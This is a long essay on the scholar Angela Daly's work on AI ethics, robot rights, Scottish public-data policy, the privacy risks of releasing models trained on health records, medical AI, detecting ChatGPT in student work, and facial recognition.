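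The pillars have as much difficulty with conflicting interests as the book's principles did. If someone was killed in a riot, the victim's family is also part of the community and has a strong interest in the police finding the killer. The Supreme Court's test at least requires a judge to weigh that interest against the protesters' privacy. It might permit a search for one murder suspect but forbid a database of everyone who attends a march.

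Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar who has also studied philosophy, worried in 2020 that attacks on ethics washing could turn into "ethics bashing". By this she meant that critics treat ethics as nothing more than the lists companies publish and so dismiss moral reasoning altogether. In a later article in Green and colleagues' collection, she seeks a middle ground between ethics washing and ethics bashing. Daly, Devitt and Mann agree that ethics in the wider sense still matters, but they use the term "Good Data" rather than try to reclaim the word "ethics", which they think the debate has tarnished.

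This reply is only partly convincing. Deciding which data is good requires the same moral reasoning that Bietti defends, and the chapter relies on a theory of moral facts. A company could also adopt "good data" as a slogan as easily as it adopted "ethical AI". The new name does add an explicit political aim, which would be awkward for a large company to endorse.

Daly and colleagues acknowledge that their ideal is out of reach. Communities would need their own data, storage and data scientists, but AI is expensive, so companies and governments currently build most of it. They write that it is unclear what kind of economy would allow genuinely ethical AI, "but certainly not current ones", and that the best outcome may require replacing neoliberal capitalism. This goes further than Daly's first book, in which she blamed neoliberalism for the gaps in EU law.

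In the meantime they recommend gradual improvement through law, software design, social norms and markets together. Their examples include the Fairphone, a smartphone whose makers try to produce it ethically, and protests by workers at Google and Amazon. They also praised DoNotPay, a service that wrote letters contesting parking fines, for helping people who could not afford legal advice. The US Federal Trade Commission later accused DoNotPay of deceptively advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one, and finalised an order against the company in 2025.

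### Rights for robots

In *Recognising rights for robots*, Bennett and Daly (2020) ask whether the law could, will and should treat robots as legal persons. A legal person is anything that can have legal duties and rights, such as the right to own property or to sue. Companies are legal persons even though they are not human.

Bennett and Daly think the law could do this, because the category of legal person has changed repeatedly. It is still changing. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) reports that a New Zealand politician has introduced a bill to recognise whales as legal persons and that a coalition of Indigenous tribes has granted the Colorado River the same status.

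Bennett and Daly are less sure that it will happen, since intellectual property law had not recognised AI as a holder of rights despite its ability to create and invent. The Cambridge chapter mentions two Chinese courts that disagreed in 2019 about copyright in work produced with AI. Even the Shenzhen court that upheld copyright gave it to Tencent, not to its software. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled that only a human can be an inventor under British patent law, which supports Bennett and Daly's caution.

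In their view, whether robots should have rights depends on what the reform is for. In 2017 the European Parliament had asked the Commission to consider a legal status for advanced robots, partly so that someone would be liable for the damage they cause. If a delivery robot were a legal person and injured a pedestrian, the pedestrian could sue it, but the claim would be worthless unless someone had set money aside. The manufacturer might also escape blame. Compulsory insurance would compensate the pedestrian without giving the robot any rights.

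Birhane and van Dijk (2020) argue in *Robot Rights?* that robots are not the kind of thing that can have rights or be denied them. On their account, being human means living through a body among other people, and machines are part of how people do this, much as a cane extends a blind person's reach. For the same reason, they disagree with the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's argument that robots should be slaves. They hold that only a being that could have been free can be enslaved.

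They compare mistreating a robot to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers believed they were giving painful electric shocks to a man who was really an actor. Some volunteers were traumatised, but the actor was unharmed. Similarly, they argue, cruelty to a robot might damage the person responsible or society, but it does the robot no injustice. They also object that the debate distracts from people AI already harms through biased software, exploited labour and the loss of privacy.

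The argument about human experience does not really answer Bennett and Daly, because a company has no body or feelings and is still a legal person. It works better against those who believe robots deserve rights for their own sake, but even then it depends on a view of the mind that many philosophers reject. The objection about distraction is stronger, and close to Daly's own complaint that AI ethics ignores power. Bennett and Daly's question about purpose partly answers it, because a lawmaker who has to state the purpose of robot rights must also say which people would benefit. If the main beneficiary is a manufacturer that wants to avoid paying for injuries, there is little reason to grant those rights.

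## Dundee and Newcastle, 2021 to 2026: public data, medical AI and student use of ChatGPT

Daly became Professor of Law and Technology at Dundee in 2021, a post she held jointly in the law school and the Leverhulme Research Centre for Forensic Science, which works on scientific evidence used in court. She also chaired the centre's ethics committee and was an assistant director of the law school's Centre for Freedom of Information, according to the University of Dundee. She had previously mostly assessed rules and principles written by others, but at Dundee public bodies also asked her to help draft some.

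### Access to public data

Scottish public bodies hold personal data about nearly everyone in the country, including health records. Companies sometimes ask to use it, for instance to develop a medical product. UK data protection law allows this in some circumstances, but officials told the Scottish Government they were unsure how to answer such requests. In 2017 legal researchers had described a "culture of caution", in which officials misunderstood the law, lacked the staff to deal with requests and feared a public backlash. In 2022 the government started a programme called Unlocking the Value of Data and appointed Daly to chair its independent expert group.

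The Independent Expert Group's members came from universities, the NHS, local government, a racial equality organisation and two companies, Canon Medical Research Europe and Fujitsu UK. They met nine times. The group's *Unlocking the value of data*, which the government published in August 2023, contains a policy statement, seven principles and 19 recommendations. According to the policy statement, companies that use public-sector personal data should do so in a way that benefits the public, and officials should consider people's rights, any harm the use might cause, and how the public will share in the value it creates.

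If a company wanted ten years of hospital scans to train software that detects lung cancer, the recommendations would require it to explain how the public would benefit, and someone would later check whether this had happened. Officials would assess the effects on privacy and equality, and both sides would be open about the arrangement. In return, the NHS might get a lower price for the software. The group also wanted "red lines" that would rule out some purposes entirely, perhaps including the use of the same scans to set insurance premiums.

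The report cites *Good Data*, which calls for people to control the data about them. The expert group was more cautious. It wanted the public much more involved but left the decisions to government.

The programme was supposed to produce a framework that officials could use, but Independent Expert Group members concluded that 15 months was too short, so the officials who had asked for help still had no procedure to follow. The government had described the programme as "citizen led", but most of the public's involvement consisted of a webinar and two focus groups, one online and one in Inverness. Few companies took part. The group's peer reviewer, Xaroula Kerasidou, was also one of Daly's regular co-authors, so the review was not fully independent.

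The group also questioned the programme's premise that valuable data was inaccessible. Scotland's science advisers had reported a ten-month delay early in the pandemic because nobody had agreed how to handle data in an emergency. But the group could not tell whether the delay had affected any company's request, and it asked for better evidence that the existing procedures needed to change.

Its remit did not cover companies that supply the infrastructure where public bodies store their data. A cloud company that stores health records may have more lasting power over a health service than one that asks to study them once. Daly had examined this kind of power in her first book.

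The government had responded by January 2025, when HTN's *New report offers recommendations to unlock value of Scotland’s public sector* (2025) covered its reply. The Scottish Government's *Independent Expert Group for the Unlocking the Value of Data Programme report* accepts the policy statement and goes further by saying that companies must share any economic value with the public. The government asked Research Data Scotland, which helps researchers access public data, to develop the missing framework through pilots. These would initially cover research using individual records with identifying details removed.

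On the more demanding recommendations, the Scottish Government committed itself to less:

- **Red lines:** it listed no forbidden purposes, and relied on data protection law and on existing panels of experts and members of the public who examine requests.
- **Sharing benefits:** it would explore whether a pilot using NHS data was feasible.
- **Trust in companies:** it declined to add a test of whether a company is fit to have access, because the usual approach is to accredit individual researchers.

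The last of these is the most significant refusal. Accrediting researchers makes careless handling of data less likely, but it does not control what their employer does with the results. The government did promise to apply the seven principles in its pilots, but the principles have no legal force. Daly and her co-authors had found the same weakness in most AI ethics principles.

Daly next led an independent review of the research data policy of the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), which funds much of Britain's social science. The policy covers how researchers should manage and share the data they collect. The project, *Doing ESRC Data Better*, ran from September 2023 to May 2024, and her colleagues included the economist Paul Allanson and the forensic scientist Niamh Nic Daeid. The team surveyed people about the policy. According to the University of Dundee, it deposited the survey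 data with the UK Data Service in April 2025 for other researchers to use.

### Releasing models trained on health records

In 2022 Daly also worked on GRAIMATTER, an eight-month project led by Emily Jefferson, a health data researcher at Dundee. It examined what can go wrong when researchers train an AI model on confidential records and then release it.

Researchers often study such records inside a trusted research environment, a secure system in which they can analyse data but cannot take it away. Staff replace names with codes beforehand and check every result before it leaves. These checks work well for tables and graphs. If a table shows that one person in a small village has a rare disease, staff can see the problem and remove the figure.

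A trained model is much harder to check because it is usually a large file of numbers that nobody can read. In *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021), Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues found that these environments had no mature process for checking models and relied partly on manual inspection that was probably inadequate.

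The danger arises because a model learns by adjusting its numbers until its predictions fit the training records. If it fits them too closely, it partly memorises them. In a membership inference attack, an attacker who has obtained the model enters the details of someone they know and checks how confident its prediction is. If it is much more confident than it is about similar people, that person's record was probably in the training data. If all the training records came from an HIV clinic, the attacker has learned that the person was probably a patient there.

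In a model inversion attack, someone uses the model's predictions to estimate details of the people in the training data. A dishonest researcher could also hide patients' records among the model's numbers and recover them outside.

*GRAIMATTER Green Paper* (Jefferson, Liley and colleagues, 2022) sets out draft recommendations for dealing with these risks. Daly was one of its 19 authors, who included two public and patient advocates. According to *GRAIMatter* (Jefferson, 2022), the team planned to recommend free software for measuring and reducing the risk, technical and legal controls, and training for staff and researchers. The team also built an early version of such software, which simulates attacks on a model. If an attack succeeds, staff can refuse to release the model or ask the researcher to retrain it so that it memorises less.

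*SACRO-ML*, a later software package, does this more fully. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) explains that the package can also assess some of the risk before training begins, which saves researchers from spending time and money on a model they will probably not be allowed to release. Passing these tests does not prove a model safe, since someone may invent a better attack after its release.

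Daly worked on the legal and ethical side of the project. In *Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data* (2023), Kerasidou, Malone, Daly and colleagues pointed out that lawyers disagree about whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. If it is, data protection law applies to the model, and someone has to specify the risks and controls before its release. If it is not, patients may have little protection once it is released. They complained that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had not said what the controls should be or who was responsible for them.

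This complaint is still fairly accurate. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) still describes the regulator as offering general advice rather than practical guidance and tools. In the EU, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, said in December 2024 that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that regulators should decide case by case whether a model is.

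Kerasidou and colleagues also argue that one ethical review at the start of a project is not enough. A model may pass from one user to another, and someone may later combine it with other data that makes patients identifiable. They suggest checks before and after a model is built and again when it is released, though they admit this would need far more resources.

Repeated checks would help while the model is still inside the secure environment, but much less once it is on a public site such as GitHub, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. It might be safer to keep sensitive models inside and let outsiders send them questions. Attackers can still learn something from the answers, but staff could limit the number of questions and cut off anyone who misuses the system.

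The paper also states, too simply, that the more accurate an algorithm is, the less private it is. A model that memorises the patient records it was trained on reveals more about those patients and often performs worse on new ones, so reducing memorisation can improve both privacy and accuracy. Some stronger protections, such as adding random noise during training, do usually make a model less accurate.

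### AI in health care

Daly and Kerasidou continued to work together on medical AI. In *Beyond techno-optimism*, Morley, Kerasidou and colleagues (2025) criticise a decade of UK AI policy. Since 2015, governments have published a plan for AI roughly every two years, each time promising that Britain would lead the world and that the NHS would be among the main beneficiaries. The authors accept that AI might save staff time and shorten waits for results. But they argue that it is especially hard to introduce in health care, because the regulations are complex, responsibility within the NHS is fragmented, its computer systems are outdated and its data is sensitive. They also think the NHS has good reason to be wary of private partners, and that it needs, but lacks, a single plan that runs from developing AI to using it with patients.

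Later evidence supports the point about fragmentation. In *A system-level analysis of challenges and strategies for scaling artificial intelligence*, a study of the NHS AI Lab, interviewees were unsure which organisation was responsible for what, and described duplicated work and slow decisions. Even without a plan, more doctors are using AI. *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* reports that 52% of the UK general practitioners it surveyed used generative AI, compared with 25% in a 2025 survey and 20% in 2024. The three surveys covered different groups of doctors, so the rate of growth is uncertain, but the increase is large.

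Patients use such tools too. In *Artificial Intelligence in Digital Self-Diagnosis Tools*, Mentzou, Rogers and colleagues (2025) examined research on symptom checkers, which are websites and apps that ask people about their symptoms and suggest a diagnosis or how urgently to seek care. Daly was one of six authors, who worked in psychology, medicine, politics, law and ethics. They carried out an overview of reviews, a summary of other researchers' summaries of the evidence. In September 2023 they searched three databases and Google Scholar for reviews published since 2019. They screened 3,447 articles and kept 12, which covered 131 identifiable studies and other articles, plus some that the team could not separate out.

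Evidence that symptom checkers are accurate was limited, and most of it came from simulations or controlled experiments rather than ordinary use. Users were generally satisfied but often did not follow the advice. Developers tend to make the tools cautious, so they send many people to a doctor unnecessarily. This protects someone whose chest pain turns out to be a heart attack. Governments promote these tools partly to reduce demand on the health service, but the caution may increase it.

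Private companies develop many medical AI tools and often do not disclose how the tools work or what data they were trained on. Companies have also evaluated their own products. A tool may work poorly for groups that are underrepresented in its training data. Mentzou and colleagues give the example of skin cancer software, which was trained mainly on pictures of light skin and would probably perform worse on darker skin.

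They also found that researchers used the term "AI" loosely. They could be confident that a tool used AI in only 34 of the 131 articles (26%). Another 84 mentioned only an "algorithm", which could be a fixed series of questions that a programmer wrote by hand. The difference also matters for regulation, because an inspector can read through a fixed series of questions and find the one that gives bad advice, but cannot do this with a neural network. A rule that treats both as "AI" will probably suit one of them badly.

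The overview is mainly useful for showing what researchers had and had not studied. It does not combine the accuracy figures from different studies into one estimate. It covers only publications in English, and the authors note that reviews are rare in law, so legal scholarship may be missing. The underlying articles date from 2001 to 2022, so they leave out people who describe their symptoms to a general-purpose chatbot, which can discuss almost any illness but was not designed as a medical device.

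### ChatGPT in student assessments

In January 2026 Daly and four co-authors, Gramcheva, Horasan, Ogden and Paskalev, published *Marking the Morass* in the *Edinburgh Law Review*. The eight-page comment examines whether UK law lecturers can identify ChatGPT use in student assessments. Universities need to know because many rely on a marker's suspicion to start a misconduct case.

A medical school in Wales tested whether 34 markers could tell scripts written by ChatGPT from scripts written by students. Only 23% of the markers correctly identified ChatGPT's undergraduate scripts, and 19% its postgraduate ones. AI use may be easier to detect in law essays, since a lecturer can look up a cited case and discover that it does not exist. But newer models invent fewer cases, and students can check the citations themselves. In Scottish Legal News' *AI cheating cases on the rise among Scots law students*,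 Thomas Lancaster, an expert on academic integrity at Imperial College London, said that AI use is nearly impossible to identify when a student rewrites the text heavily or takes only ideas from it.

A university that punished students on a marker's suspicion alone would punish many innocent ones, even if the marker was fairly good. If ChatGPT wrote 20 of 100 essays, a lecturer who spotted half of those and wrongly suspected one in ten of the others would report ten students who cheated and eight who did not.

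For the same reason, official figures are a poor guide to how many students use AI. Scottish Legal News reports that the University of the West of Scotland recorded fewer than five misconduct cases among law students in each academic year from 2022 to 2025, and that only one case in the last of those years involved ChatGPT. This could mean that few students used it improperly, or that markers rarely noticed. Universities can partly avoid the problem by holding supervised exams or asking students to explain their work in person, but both take more staff time.

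### Facial recognition in Scotland

Daly and her co-authors had already criticised the Indian police's facial recognition system. In September 2024 she contributed to press coverage of Police Scotland's interest in the technology. According to the headline recorded by the University of Dundee, the force faced calls to abandon its plans amid warnings that the technology was "not fit" and "unethical".

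Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of people the police are looking for. Police forces that favour it argue that it finds dangerous suspects and missing people whom officers would overlook in a crowd. Critics reply that it also scans everyone else, nearly all of whom the police have no reason to suspect. If the software wrongly matched one face in a thousand, it would flag about 50 innocent people in a football crowd of 50,000. Officers can check each match before they stop anyone, which reduces the harm from errors but doesn't protect the privacy of the people scanned.

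The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has since raised similar concerns. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026, includes scanning faces in public without consent among the uses of AI that affect human rights, and calls for an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The committee also argues that the law lets large AI developers pass too much liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to prevent harm. Daly has long made a similar argument about private power, although the committee reached its view through its own inquiry.

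### The move to Newcastle

Daly was still at Dundee when Mentzou and colleagues published their overview in June 2025. The Academy of Social Sciences, which elected her a fellow that autumn, calls the Dundee chair her most recent post. By mid-2026 she was a professor in the School of Law and Justice at the University of Newcastle in Australia, so she probably left Dundee in late 2025 or early 2026, although some of Dundee's pages still list her as a professor there. She also became a visiting professor at Warwick and divides her time between Australia, Europe and the UK, according to Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation on whose advisory council she sits. She has served on the board of a similar organisation in Norway.

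In her interview with the Academy of Social Sciences, Daly said that the most urgent task for social scientists was to study climate change, conflict and inequality together, as a "polycrisis". She acknowledged that she had given little attention to conflict in her own work until then. She also worried that some British universities might not survive, and urged social scientists to make a stronger case for the value of their research and teaching.
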